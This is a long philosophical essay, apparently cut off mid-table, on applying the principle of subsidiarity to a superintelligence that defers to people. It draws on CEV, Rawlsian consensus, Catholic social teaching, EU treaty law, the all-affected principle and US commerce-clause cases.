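# Subsidiarity and superintelligence: which decisions belong to individuals, communities or all of humanity

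## What is being decided when a superintelligence defers to people?

Subsidiarity is the principle that the most local level able to handle a matter should decide it. A family decides what it eats, a town decides where its bus stops go, and a national government steps in only where neither can manage. People developed the principle for human institutions, which are slow, short of money and often ignorant of what happens in the next county. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, would have none of these weaknesses. Nobody has built one, but if one carried out what people collectively choose, somebody would have to decide which choices belong to individuals, which to groups and which to all of humanity.

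A superintelligence defers to people when it does what they choose, even where it judges that something else would be better for them. We assume throughout that it defers competently and in good faith. Many researchers doubt that anyone knows how to build such a system, and that doubt is serious, but a political problem would remain even if they solved the technical one.

The instruction "do what people choose" is incomplete, because people choose different things and often choose them for each other. A superintelligence that defers to people also needs to know whose choice counts on which matter. A decision can belong to an individual, a community or humanity as a whole. A community here is any group smaller than humanity that makes rules for its members, such as a family, a congregation or a state. How a community reaches its decision, whether by majority vote or by the word of its elders,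 is a separate question.

Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would have to determine whose instructions to follow in each of these four cases. An adult wants it to erase her painful memories. The people of a religious valley want no AI tutors for their children. Prospective parents want a genetic change that all their descendants would inherit. A group of enthusiasts wants to launch self-replicating probes that would claim other star systems.

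### Why the level matters more than it did

Local people now make many of their decisions by default. A national government may forbid a practice, but it has to find the people who carry on regardless, pay inspectors to travel to them and persuade courts to convict. Often this isn't worth the trouble, so a remote district keeps its customs even though no one granted it the right to. Distance, cost and weak enforcement protect local choices that a constitution would otherwise have to protect.

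A superintelligence serving the capital would remove all of these obstacles. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a legislature, which can create only a few policies at a time, with a powerful AI agent that might take millions of actions a minute. Some would affect one person briefly, and others would shape humanity's long-term future. Unlike a parliament, the agent would have time to consider one woman's memories and one valley's schoolrooms.

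Enforcement could change as much as attention. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an essay prompted by a quarrel between the AI company Anthropic and the American Department of War, forecasts that within twenty years AIs will make up 99 percent of the workforce in the military, the government and the private sector, including soldiers and police. This is a guess, but the point would hold even if it were wrong by decades. Human police officers sometimes refuse an order, look the other way or arrive late, and a good deal of local freedom depends on that. The essay asks whom an AI workforce would answer to, and who gets to decide.

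Small communities would gain the same power over their own members. At present a teenager in the valley can walk over the ridge and borrow a book that the elders dislike. She could not if a superintelligence enforced the valley's rule.

All this assumes a single system that can enforce any decision everywhere, so a matter stays local only if somebody decides that it should. If several rival systems held one another in check, some matters might still stay local because nobody could impose a decision on everyone.

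### Beginning with all of humanity

The oldest detailed proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), gives the first decision to all of humanity. It sets out what a superintelligence should aim at, assuming its builders have solved the technical problem of giving it a particular aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote the essay for the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

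Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea in two ways. First, the system would work out what people would choose if they were better informed, thought faster, were closer to the people they hope to be, and had matured further together. Second, it would do this for everyone. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a short later summary on a forum used by many of Yudkowsky's readers, describes a prediction made for humanity as a whole, from which the system picks out the desires that converge.

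In Yudkowsky's account, convergence differs from a majority vote because agreement counts for more when people hold a wish strongly and without self-contradiction. A firm preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a confused one held by 60 percent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than steering everyone towards a particular future. While writing the essay, he came to regard these weightings as provisional. He also came to regard as provisional his best-known remark about levels, that humanity's volition should choose a small set of universal background rules and leave the details of individual lives alone. The rules would resemble laws of nature more than legislation, and people could learn all of them in a reasonable time. This division between humanity and individuals is only his guess at what people would choose, which CEV is meant to find out.

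Yudkowsky argues that the system should not start by granting each person's wishes separately, because that choice could not be reversed. An arrangement built on individual volitions needs rules about who counts as an individual and what happens when two volitions conflict. No individual volition could rewrite those rules, so any mistake the programmers made in them would be permanent. A collective arrangement could later hand everything over to individuals if people turned out to want that, but the reverse is impossible. He calls this a one-way hatch. His example is a six-month-old baby, whose mind may contain no wish to grow into an adult human. A system that extrapolated only the baby's volition might turn the child into something else, and the parents would have no say.

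This is a good argument against fixing individual sovereignty in code before anyone has thought it through, but it is less reassuring about what comes afterwards. The hatch opens only if the collective chooses to open it, and Yudkowsky concedes that the collective might not. He sees a real possibility that an 80 percent bloc would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. Christian Rovner, a correspondent, objected that he wanted a minority's belief in an inalienable right to have force over its own members and nobody else. Yudkowsky replied that this would already build the individual level into the structure. He expected humanity's volition to add a bill of rights, but he would not write one into the starting design because he thought that would amount to the programmers taking over the world. The safeguard he allowed was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome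 and could only approve it or switch the system off.

Communities have little role in the scheme. Yudkowsky mentions in passing that the starting design would not settle whether France or Germany gets Alsace-Lorraine. He also imagines an American of 1800 looking at the year 2000, horrified that federal law had imposed on every state an answer to whether black people were people, when the whites of each state might have voted on it themselves. He uses the example to argue that the past should not have a veto over moral progress, but it also describes a local majority that few people today would want a superintelligence to obey.

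One technical feature of CEV favours decisions at the level of all humanity. Yudkowsky suggests that a system might predict some wishes of the planet's population far more reliably than those of any single person, as a pollster can call an election without knowing how one voter will vote. If so, the system would be more reliable when setting a few rules for everyone than when telling the woman with painful memories what she really wanted. It would also be deferring only loosely, because it would act on predicted choices. Yudkowsky accepts that between humans, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. But he thinks a far more powerful helper needs different precautions, and he expects direct voting to take over as people mature.

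Konya and colleagues also include everyone, but they start with what people choose now. Their "will of humanity" is every living person's considered preferences about the future, so far as those preferences move people to act. They picture it as a table with a row for each person and a column for each "item", such as a wish, a value or a description of a possible future. Each cell records how well that item fits that person's will. A system that serves the will of humanity chooses the action whose likely consequences, over all later times, best fit the table.

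They do say that a system that affects all humans, such as the United Nations or perhaps a superintelligence, should answer to the full will of humanity. They add that they are not advocating such a superintelligence, only saying what it should answer to if it existed. In their view, a system that affects only some people, such as a local government, should answer to the will of those people.

This sounds close to subsidiarity, but the rule matches each system to a group of people, while the hard questions are about which matters each group should decide. If the valley's school board runs the classrooms, the rule points to the people the board affects, who are mostly the valley's residents. If a superintelligence runs the classrooms along with everything else on Earth, the rule points to all of humanity, even though the children and the tutors are the same. Konya and colleagues note that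 a global system might work through many local ones, which would leave room for the valley to make some decisions, but someone would still have to decide which matters go to the local systems.

Their table makes it possible to state the problem exactly. Assigning a matter to a level means choosing which rows count in a given column. If one of their sample items, "Alice feels no back pain", belongs to the individual, only Alice's row counts. For another, "Americans can't work on Sundays", the rows that count might be those of Americans, of Americans who would have to stop working, or of everyone who trades with them. Turning many rows into one decision requires an aggregation function. Konya and colleagues expressly take no position on which function is right, although most of the argument about levels is implicit in that choice.

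They also calculate that if each person on Earth contributed a single item to the table, and everybody then spent a whole year judging items at ten seconds each, they would complete only 0.04 percent of it. Finishing it would take more than thirty lifetimes. A superintelligence that tried to consult everyone about everything would therefore have to infer almost all of their judgments. But if only Alice's judgment counts on a question about her own back, it needs only her answer.

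### Beginning with the societies that exist

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that even someone who had found the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone else of it. Building that morality into a powerful AI would therefore mean imposing it. Gabriel borrows a remedy from the American political philosopher John Rawls. People who differ about religion and the good life may still endorse the same principles for a limited subject, each for their own reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus.

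The most direct way to apply the idea is to align an AI with the principles of justice of the society where it operates, provided those principles have the right kind of support there. This is already happening in a small way, as American critics have judged parole algorithms against the American criminal justice system's own ideas of fairness. Each society would then live with AI on terms it had endorsed, without having to accept a foreign morality.

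Gabriel thinks this can succeed only up to a point. Some societies widely support practices that are oppressive or dangerous to human life, and controlling a territory does not give them a right to use AI for those practices. Decent societies also come into conflict, often because each acts on what it sincerely believes is right, and domestic principles cannot settle these conflicts. Finally, advanced AI may be a global technology that is hard to divide between countries. Gabriel compares it to the internet, whose basic protocols have remained influential despite governments' attempts to localise it.

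The comparison with the internet may hold for the AI of 2020, but it is doubtful for a superintelligence. A system able to enforce one rule everywhere could presumably also enforce thousands of different rules in different places, so uniformity would be a choice. Gabriel's other two reasons don't depend on the technology, and a more capable system makes them more pressing, since an oppressive majority would be worse if it had a superintelligence.

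He therefore looks for principles supported by a global overlapping consensus, and finds the best candidate in human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But rights against harm, which have wide support, only rule out certain actions and give little guidance on what to pursue. Rights to goods and services would guide an AI more fully, but fewer people accept them. Human rights doctrine also mainly concerns what states owe individuals, so it needs reworking before it can guide an AI.

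Gabriel also considers the many published codes of AI ethics. He cites a 2019 survey in which Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 of them and found convergence on five principles, including transparency and privacy. They also found that the codes differed on what those principles meant and how to carry them out, and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in writing them. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature.

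In this comparison, individuals have rights, societies choose their own principles, and the world sets limits on both. A religious valley inside a larger country has no clear place. It could count as a society with its own consensus or as a minority within another society, and the answer to the question about tutors might depend on which.

### The argument of November 2026

In late 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that executives at other companies were objecting to a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the sources described a consensus among some employees that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep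 it. Anthropic disputed this.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reprinted in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called turning over governance to AI a terrible idea and compared it to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised faster and better decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, legitimacy and self-determination should come first. Castro (2026) observed in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei was distinguishing whether machines should govern people from how much work people should let them do unsupervised.

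That quarrel is about whether to defer to people at all, and most who spoke publicly said yes. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, is less confident that saying so will be enough. In *The Silent Consensus*, a Hyperdimensional essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, he describes companies that take human managers "off the wheel" because the managers slow them down, until humans have lost their leading role in commerce without anyone voting to give it up. He thinks the technology industry has plenty of positive visions of machines but none of institutions.

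Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* includes the objection that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such a technology, and that Amodei has made that choice for everybody else. On this view, a company has made a decision that affects all of humanity and then consults about 1,000 Americans on the details. The same article quotes Amodei telling CBS that he would favour "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of democratically elected governments, because a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He is proposing a level of governance between the state and humanity as a whole.

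His post comes closer to allocating decisions. He says no single decision-maker should determine which tasks people automate. He expects society, governments and AI companies each to make some of these decisions, and individuals to make the rest as consumers with different preferences. The list leaves out a congregation or a valley, unless "society" covers them. He also doesn't say which decisions go to whom, so every party on the list could claim a say over AI tutors for the valley's children.

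## What does the principle of subsidiarity say?

Amodei's list of deciders doesn't include a rule for dividing decisions among them. Subsidiarity is one of the few rules that lawyers and philosophers have proposed for this. The idea is much older than the name, and its meaning has changed so much over the centuries that two people who endorse it might still disagree about the valley's AI tutors.

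### From granaries to treaties

In *Subsidiarity*, the Oslo philosopher Andreas Follesdal (2025) finds forms of the idea in many places and periods. The Confucian thinker Mencius, writing in the fourth century BC, gave families the main responsibility for people who could not care for themselves. If a family could not help, its neighbours should, and the duty passed to the ruler only if the neighbours could not either. The ruler must not tax families so heavily that they could no longer do their part, and he must keep granaries for people with nobody to turn to, such as orphans and childless old people. So families had a claim to be helped as well as to be left alone. Most rulers ignored this advice, although the Song and Ming dynasties kept granaries and punished officials who neglected them.

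Aristotle also divided tasks among communities by their size. Households and villages provide the necessities of life, and the city-state protects these smaller groups and makes a full human life possible, since he thought belonging to a political community was part of living well. His scheme treated women and slaves as instruments of other people's happiness, and Follesdal takes this as a reminder that it matters who has the authority to draw up such schemes.

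In early Ganda society, in what is now Uganda, the chief's task was to help the tribes achieve their own good, and the head of a dissatisfied tribe could withdraw from the chief's jurisdiction. Follesdal notes that the possibility of leaving gives local units some power over the centre. They would not have this power over a superintelligence whose reach covered the planet, because they could not leave.

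In Europe the question became urgent when states began to claim authority over bodies that had long governed themselves, such as cities, guilds, universities and churches. Johannes Althusius, a Calvinist jurist, published his *Politica* in 1603 and served as the legal officer of Emden, a Calvinist city in a Lutheran province of a Catholic empire. Michael Da Silva's *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups* (2025) explains that Althusius defended such places by arguing that each association meets needs its members could not meet without it, so a larger body may enter its domain only where those needs require it. A ruler who wanted to limit a city's authority also had to argue for this in public.

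The Catholic Church gave the principle its modern form. In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on the condition of workers, Pope Leo XIII argued that the same right of association justifies both the state and trade unions. In paragraph 79 of *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), Pius XI called it gravely wrong to take from individuals what they can accomplish by their own efforts and give it to the community. He thought it just as wrong to give a larger association what a smaller one can do. He accepted that, because conditions had changed, only large associations could now do many things that small ones used to do.

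Pius asks whether the smaller body can do the job, not whether the larger one could do it better. This distinction would matter a great deal if the larger body had a superintelligence.

Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union sets two conditions for the Union to act in areas where it does not have exclusive power. Member states must be unable to sufficiently achieve the aim themselves, whether nationally, regionally or locally, and the Union must be able to achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. National parliaments can object when they think either condition is not met.

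A Union with a superintelligence could outperform any national ministry, but that alone would not satisfy Article 5(3), because the advantage has to come from the scale or effects of the action. Whether a member state could achieve an aim itself would also depend on whether it had access to the superintelligence. With that access, a small town might run a hospital system that now requires a whole country. So the treaty's wording would favour local decisions if every level of government had access, and central ones if only the Union did.

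### A presumption and its rivals

Follesdal defines subsidiarity as a rebuttable presumption in favour of the more local unit. It applies when people establish an authority, when they divide powers between authorities and when an authority uses its powers. The burden of argument falls on whoever wants to centralise. Anyone who wanted to overrule the parents in the valley about AI tutors would have to show that a wider authority would better achieve a relevant aim, and the parents would not have to prove that they are right.

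Under Da Silva and Weinstock's definition in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*, the local unit has the final say, so no other body may substitute its own decision or impose a fine. They add that most definitions grant this only to a unit capable of dealing with the matter. They also admit that nobody agrees on what makes a unit "closest" to a decision, which could mean nearest to the place or nearest to the people affected.

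Most legal versions of the principle start with a province or a city. *Subsidiarity*, an encyclopedia entry by libertarian writers, starts with the individual and moves outwards through families and voluntary associations to local, national and global government. This wider range suits a superintelligence better, because requests like that of the woman with painful memories concern an individual.

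Follesdal compares the presumption with several alternatives. Countries can do without a general rule and make a treaty whenever a problem comes up, as they often do. They can also write a list that assigns each subject to a level, as the European Union does for some subjects. A list lets people look up who decides, but it does not cover matters that its drafters did not foresee. A constitution drafted fifty years ago, for example, would not have mentioned memory erasure or self-replicating probes.

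Another option is to presume that decisions belong to the centre. Some constitutions do this by leaving every power they don't mention with the central government. Yudkowsky's proposal is similar, because humanity's volition decides first and may later pass matters down to individuals. Under such a rule, the woman would need humanity's permission to have her memories erased, or at least its general permission for choices of that kind.

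The all-affected principle holds that the people a decision affects should make it. Some writers call this subsidiarity too, but the two can conflict. If a mountain village wants to dam its stream, Follesdal's presumption leaves the decision to the village unless someone makes the case for taking it away, while the all-affected principle gives the farmers downstream a say from the start.

If a superintelligence made hundreds of new things possible in a year, the default would matter more than it does now, because most of those things would not be on anyone's list.

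### Competence and self-determination

People defend the presumption on two grounds. The first is competence, because local people often know more about local matters and can fit a decision to what they want. The second is self-determination, because people have reason to run their own affairs even when somebody else would run them better. Human governments seldom have to choose between these grounds, because a distant ministry usually knows less about a village than the villagers do.

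Under a 1998 definition by Follesdal, quoted in *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers* (Da Silva, 2023), powers should stay with the lower unit unless a central one would be more efficient or effective in achieving the state's aims. Local authority then depends on which unit performs better, and a superintelligence would probably perform better at almost everything. It could know the valley's roads and its children's reading better than the school board does.

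Even among human institutions, the argument from competence applies less widely than its defenders hoped. Da Silva gives the example of a pandemic, in which a city may know best where to put testing centres on a particular day but not know enough to run public-health policy. He doubts that local bodies generally know more about whole areas of policy, and does not see how anyone would measure whether they do.

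Self-determination does not depend on such a comparison. The Catholic legal philosopher John Finnis, whose view Da Silva also describes, holds that it is unjust for a higher authority to usurp the self-government of lower ones acting for their own members. He thinks the goods people realise in such groups are important enough to justify local rule even where it is inefficient. Even a matchmaker with a perfect record has no right to choose other people's husbands. Similarly, a congregation that writes its own liturgy, however clumsy, does something it could not do by adopting a beautiful one from a machine.

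This ground for subsidiarity still holds when someone else could do the job better, but it is weaker. Finnis accepts some inefficiency, but few people would accept an unlimited amount. Suppose that the valley runs its own waterworks and that some children die each year from infections that no one can currently prevent. If a superintelligence could prevent them, the elders' interest in running the waterworks would start to look weak. Although the waterworks would be no worse than before, insisting on local control would now mean letting preventable deaths continue. The same will happen wherever a superintelligence could achieve much more for local people than they achieve themselves.

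A wide gap matters less when little is at stake beyond the choice itself. The valley's music may be much worse than what a superintelligence would compose, but that is no reason to take the choir away. Matters such as schooling are harder because people care about choosing for themselves, and a bad choice also does serious harm, often to someone other than the chooser.

### Shielding the community or serving its members

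Subsidiarity could protect the self-determination of a community or of each person in it, and Follesdal's survey of the arguments for subsidiarity shows how much depends on which. He groups the arguments under six headings. Arguments from immunity are about protecting a unit from outside interference, and arguments from non-domination are about protection from arbitrary power. Arguments from freedom emphasize people's ability to govern their own lives, while arguments from efficiency concern the best fit between decisions and what people want. Arguments from perfectionist justice start from an account of the good human life, much as Aristotle did. Arguments from legitimacy concern when people have reason to accept an authority's decisions as binding.

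All six versions of subsidiarity justify authority by what it does for individual people. Follesdal orders them roughly from immunity-preserving versions, which protect the local unit most, to person-promoting ones. The immunity-preserving versions guard people against tyranny from outside, but they have no "quality control" over how local authorities treat individuals, and they ignore unfair differences between local units.

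Suppose the valley's elders lock up the teenager for reading a forbidden book, and she asks the superintelligence for help. Under an immunity-preserving version of the principle, it would leave her there because the matter is internal to the valley. It could easily open the door without hurting anyone, but this version protects the valley's authority regardless of how the elders use it.

On a person-promoting version, the elders have authority because this serves the people of the valley, including her. Locking her up does not serve her, so the presumption in their favour fails and outsiders may step in. They might first try to persuade or help the elders, much as Mencius's ruler had to support families before taking over from them, but her freedom would not depend on the elders' agreement.

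Follesdal shows that international institutions already apply both kinds of subsidiarity. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has a human rights declaration, and the European Court of Human Rights leaves governments a "margin of appreciation", meaning some latitude in how they apply rights. Both arrangements defer to states in the name of subsidiarity, but they give very different weight to human rights and to sovereignty. Follesdal concedes that subsidiarity alone is not enough to choose between them.

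He finds the person-promoting versions more convincing, but admits that they give weaker support to subsidiarity itself. If local authority is justified only by what it does for each member, a superintelligence that could see every household would find failures everywhere, such as parents losing their tempers and villages shunning people unfairly. If it intervened each time, the valley would have authority only on paper. A defender of these versions could reply that people also have an interest in living among others who settle their own quarrels. I think this is right, but a superintelligence would then have to weigh that interest against the harm in each case, and the presumption was supposed to make such weighing less necessary.

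Local authority and individual rights do not always conflict. Da Silva cites research on Canadian Indigenous communities that used subsidiarity to argue for their own law on matrimonial property instead of the default federal law. Local control helped them protect individual rights better than the federal government had. A person-promoting version of subsidiarity would also support the communities in this case.

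### When the higher body is a company

For most of its history, subsidiarity set limits on rulers and states. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, extends the Catholic social teaching that began with *Rerum Novarum* to artificial intelligence, and discusses human dignity, labour and the common good. He signed it on 15 May 2026 and the Holy See released it ten days later, according to Catholic World Report's *Full Text of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026).

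In 1891 private associations such as unions needed protection from the state, but with a superintelligence, families and towns might need protection from the private company that ran it. The principle can be stretched to cover this case. Da Silva distinguishes using subsidiarity to divide powers between levels of government from using it to settle disputes between an overarching authority and the groups beneath it, such as churches and universities. Da Silva says this authority is most often a government, which leaves room for other kinds. A company whose system taught the valley's children and policed its roads would have as much power over the valley as any province has.

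If a company counts as the higher body, it would have to show why the people who live with the result should not decide a matter themselves. Greater skill would not be enough, because Pius's test was whether those people could manage the matter. Althusius would add that the company must make its case in public. But this does not settle who should decide if the company fails to make its case. A national government might take over the decision in the name of subsidiarity and leave the valley no better off.

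### How much the principle settles

Da Silva objects that subsidiarity by itself does very little to determine who should hold which powers. He distinguishes the features that make a group a candidate for some authority from the reasons for giving it a particular power. A province and a city may both have a distinct culture and a good claim to govern themselves. If both want to control language policy, those claims do not settle which of them should.

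Subsidiarity is supposed to break such ties by favouring the closer unit, but Da Silva finds that closeness is hard to define. A province may own a park that lies inside a city and that people from the suburbs use more than anyone else. If someone proposes closing it to stop a disease from spreading, the province, the city and the suburbs can all claim the right to decide. Maria Cahill, a theorist he discusses, extends the presumption in favour of closer units to private associations such as boxing clubs. Anyone who wants to exclude such clubs needs a reason other than closeness.

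The values behind the presumption, such as democracy or local knowledge, do give guidance. Da Silva thinks this makes subsidiarity redundant. If the valley should control its festivals because that keeps its culture alive, the value of the culture explains why the valley should have control, and the word "subsidiarity" adds nothing. Without a value like this, the preference for the local is simply assumed. He recommends arguing from the values directly.

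He also argues that the principle tends to centralise power in practice. In 2021, Canada's Supreme Court upheld a federal law setting standards for carbon emissions, even though everyone agreed that the provinces could set their own. Several provinces had chosen not to, and the court reasoned in part that one province's refusal to cooperate could defeat the efforts of the rest. An Alberta court had invoked subsidiarity against the law, but the Supreme Court did not address that argument. Da Silva concludes that any Canadian presumption in favour of local control is very weak, and doubts that one exists.

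The Canadian case is weaker evidence than he suggests. Canada's constitution contains no subsidiarity principle, so the judges did not set aside a rule that bound them. Carbon emissions cross borders, and most versions of subsidiarity would allow a wider authority to act on them. But the case shows that a court can describe unwillingness as inability. A superintelligence that served a central authority could likewise describe any community that declined to follow its advice as unable to act.

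One of Da Silva's complaints might matter less with a superintelligence. He thinks subsidiarity works better for single issues, such as whether to close a particular park this month, than for whole subjects such as health care. Efficiency in particular changes with circumstances, so an allocation of powers that depends on it needs constant revision, which no constitution could manage. A superintelligence could revise it every day, but people could not plan around a school board whose powers changed that often, and they would have little reason to take part in it.

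The constitutional theorist N. W. Barber defends subsidiarity as a principle for every constitutional state, but within limits that Da Silva records. Barber gives each power to the unit that contains the people its use will affect, even if that unit is very large. He notes that defending local governments as a protection against tyranny does not settle which powers they need for that purpose. He also wants the federal government to remain as a supervisory backstop. Human institutions in that role rarely interfere, partly because they have other things to do. A superintelligence would never be too busy to interfere, so the conditions under which it could step in would have to be much more exact.

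Follesdal accepts part of the criticism. In an essay that Da Silva and Weinstock summarise, he still thinks subsidiarity can guide how authorities use the powers they already have, and can improve public argument about those powers. A burden of proof also helps when people must decide without knowing enough. But a superintelligence would remove much of that factual ignorance, and the remaining disputes would more often be about what people should aim for.

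Follesdal's largest concession is that subsidiarity helps only once somebody has set the ultimate objectives. For example, Europe has one top court for the European Union's law and another for human rights, and subsidiarity can justify both legal orders equally well. But when market freedoms conflict with human rights, the two orders may give priority to different sides, and subsidiarity does not show which is right.

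The same would happen with the AI tutors. If the aim is for every child to learn as much mathematics as possible, a superintelligence could easily show that the valley's schools fall short, and the presumption in their favour would fail. But the parents are doing well if the aim is to pass on the valley's way of life, and an outside authority could hardly do that for them. A superintelligence would have to know which aims count, and how much, before it could apply the principle.

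## If every choice affects everyone, is any decision local?

Subsidiarity can protect local decisions only if some decisions are local. The interdependence argument concludes that none are:

1. Everyone whom a decision affects should share in making it.
2. Every decision affects everyone to some degree.
3. So every decision belongs to humanity as a whole.

If this is right, the valley's parents could not decide about the AI tutors alone, even if everybody agreed about the aims of schooling. Children who learn less mathematics will invent and earn a little less, which makes people elsewhere very slightly poorer, so those people should have a say. The woman who wants to erase her painful memories could not decide alone either, because her friends will find her changed and will treat other people differently as a result.

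### Who counts as affected

The first step is the all-affected principle, which gave the farmers downstream a say over the mountain village's dam. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that the principle also explains why people usually vote with their neighbours. People who live close together affect one another's interests most, so a town or a country roughly matches the group that ought to decide. But if the match is only rough, some people outside the group have as good a claim to a say as those inside it.

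If everyone a decision affects should have a vote on it, it is very hard to identify exactly who should vote. Suppose a rich country is considering a large gift to a poor one. The gift would transform the poor country, while a refusal would leave it as it was, so whom the decision affects depends on the result of the vote, which depends on who votes. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome on any possible agenda. Practically everyone in the world would then have a vote on practically everything.

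The second step is still well supported. Economists call a decision's effect on people who had no part in it an externality, or spillover, and *The Problem of Externalities*, a textbook chapter, notes that almost any important activity in an interdependent economy has externalities.

The argument that no decision is local has two steps. The first is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, Warren (2017) gives the ordinary reason for this, which is that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The second step, that every choice affects everyone, is plausible only if "affect" includes effects that nobody would notice. If the first step covers only people who are significantly affected, the conclusion no longer follows.

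One possible answer is to give people more voting weight the more a decision affects them, a kind of rule that Angell and Huseby discuss in *The All Affected Principle*. But this gives local people less control than it seems to. If a decision matters a million times more to each of 500 villagers than to anyone else, eight billion outsiders with a millionth of a vote each still have 8,000 votes together, against the villagers' 500.

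In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin argues that an ideal democracy could let everyone vote but should still limit what they vote on, for reasons internal to democracy. His view leaves room for local decisions, but the all-affected principle does not determine which decisions those are.

### The farmer's wheat and the student's gun

American courts have faced the same problem, because the Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states but not commerce that stays entirely inside one. To raise the price of wheat, the federal government limited the 1941 harvest and allotted Roscoe Filburn, who had a small farm in Ohio, 11.1 acres. He sowed 23 acres and harvested 239 bushels from the extra land, for which the government penalized him $117.11. Filburn normally sold some of his wheat, fed some to his cows and poultry, and ground some into flour for his household. He argued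 that growing and eating wheat on one's own farm was a local activity.

In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could limit how much wheat a farmer grew, even for his own use. The extra wheat replaced wheat he would otherwise have bought. His own effect on the price was trivial, but many farmers did the same, and the amount they used at home varied by more than 20 percent of an average harvest. Together they could defeat Congress's attempt to raise the price, so Congress could regulate each of them.

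The law required a referendum of the farmers whom the quotas would bind, and 81 percent of the voters approved. Lawmakers had already decided whose interests counted when they gave no vote to people who bought bread, although the purpose of the quotas was to make wheat more expensive.

Half a century later, federal prosecutors charged a student with bringing a handgun to his high school in San Antonio. The government defended the law, which banned guns near schools, with a longer chain of effects. It argued that guns lead to violence, which raises everyone's insurance costs and discourages travel. It also argued that violence disrupts lessons, and that badly taught children become less productive adults, which harms the national economy.

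The Supreme Court's *United States v. Lopez* (1995) struck the law down by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that on the government's reasoning Congress could regulate divorce and child custody, or impose a national curriculum on local schools. He held that an activity had to affect interstate commerce substantially, and that having a gun near a school was not an economic activity. He conceded that this test was not precise, and cited Judge Learned Hand's comparison of society to an elastic medium that transmits every tremor, where "the only question is of their size." *Lopez* was the first decision in over fifty years to use the commerce clause to strike down a significant federal law, according to Teaching American History's *US v. Lopez*, and later majorities relied on it in 2000 and 2012.

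Rehnquist's example of a national curriculum closely resembles the valley's problem. He rejected the government's argument largely because it would leave nothing to the states. This is a good reason for people who already believe that some matters should stay local, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that.

### Which effects earn a say

John Stuart Mill faced a similar objection in *On Liberty* (1859) and answered that what matters is whether conduct affects other people directly. American courts once used directness as their test too. In 1895 the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law could not reach a combination controlling about 98 percent of the country's sugar refining, because its effect on interstate commerce was only indirect. By 1936 the court held that the size of an effect had no bearing on whether it was direct. Wickard dropped the test because a rule that ignores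 size can excuse enormous harm.

A more plausible version calls an effect indirect when it passes through somebody else's free choice. If a neighbouring town admires the valley's schools and bans AI tutors as well, the town, not the valley, is responsible for that ban, even if a superintelligence predicted it years ahead. The drawback is that almost every effect in a market passes through other people's choices. Under this version, Filburn's wheat would have been his own business, and so would any quantity of wheat that a million farmers chose to grow.

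Other philosophers count only effects that wrong someone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American libertarian Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband will change all of their lives, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Refusing a suitor violates none of his rights. The woman with painful memories is in a similar position if her sister begs her to keep the ones they share. The sister has no right to a vote, even if her loss is severe.

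This is a strong objection to the first step, because it shows that even a large effect on someone may not entitle them to a say. But somebody has to draw up the list of rights, and whichever level does so also settles much of the allocation of decisions. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* offers a broader test, under which people have a claim when a decision affects their essential interests in self-development and self-determination. A child in the valley might have a claim against her own school board under that test but not under a short libertarian list.

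In *Externality*, the economists Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962) called a spillover "Pareto-relevant" when the people it affects could pay the person responsible to act differently and leave both sides better off. Knowledge Problem, an economics newsletter, gives the example of a gardener whose flowers delight the street. If a neighbour would gladly give $20 for more flowers, and the gardener would plant more for $20, the spillover is relevant. If she already has all the flowers she wants and would keep the money without planting more, it is not. Many spillovers therefore remain after people have made every worthwhile bargain, so the existence of a spillover is not in itself a reason to intervene.

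### A festival and its neighbours

Suppose a town of 500 households holds a music festival, and 1,000 households in nearby villages can hear it. The music could stop at 10 p.m. or run for up to four more hours. For each extra hour, the table shows the value to the town and the smallest payment that would compensate the villagers for the noise.

| Extra hour | Value to the town | Cost to the villages |
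|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11 p.m. | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 11 p.m. to midnight | $30,000 | $16,000 |
| Midnight to 1 a.m. | $14,000 | $24,000 |
| 1 to 2 a.m. | $6,000 | $32,000 |

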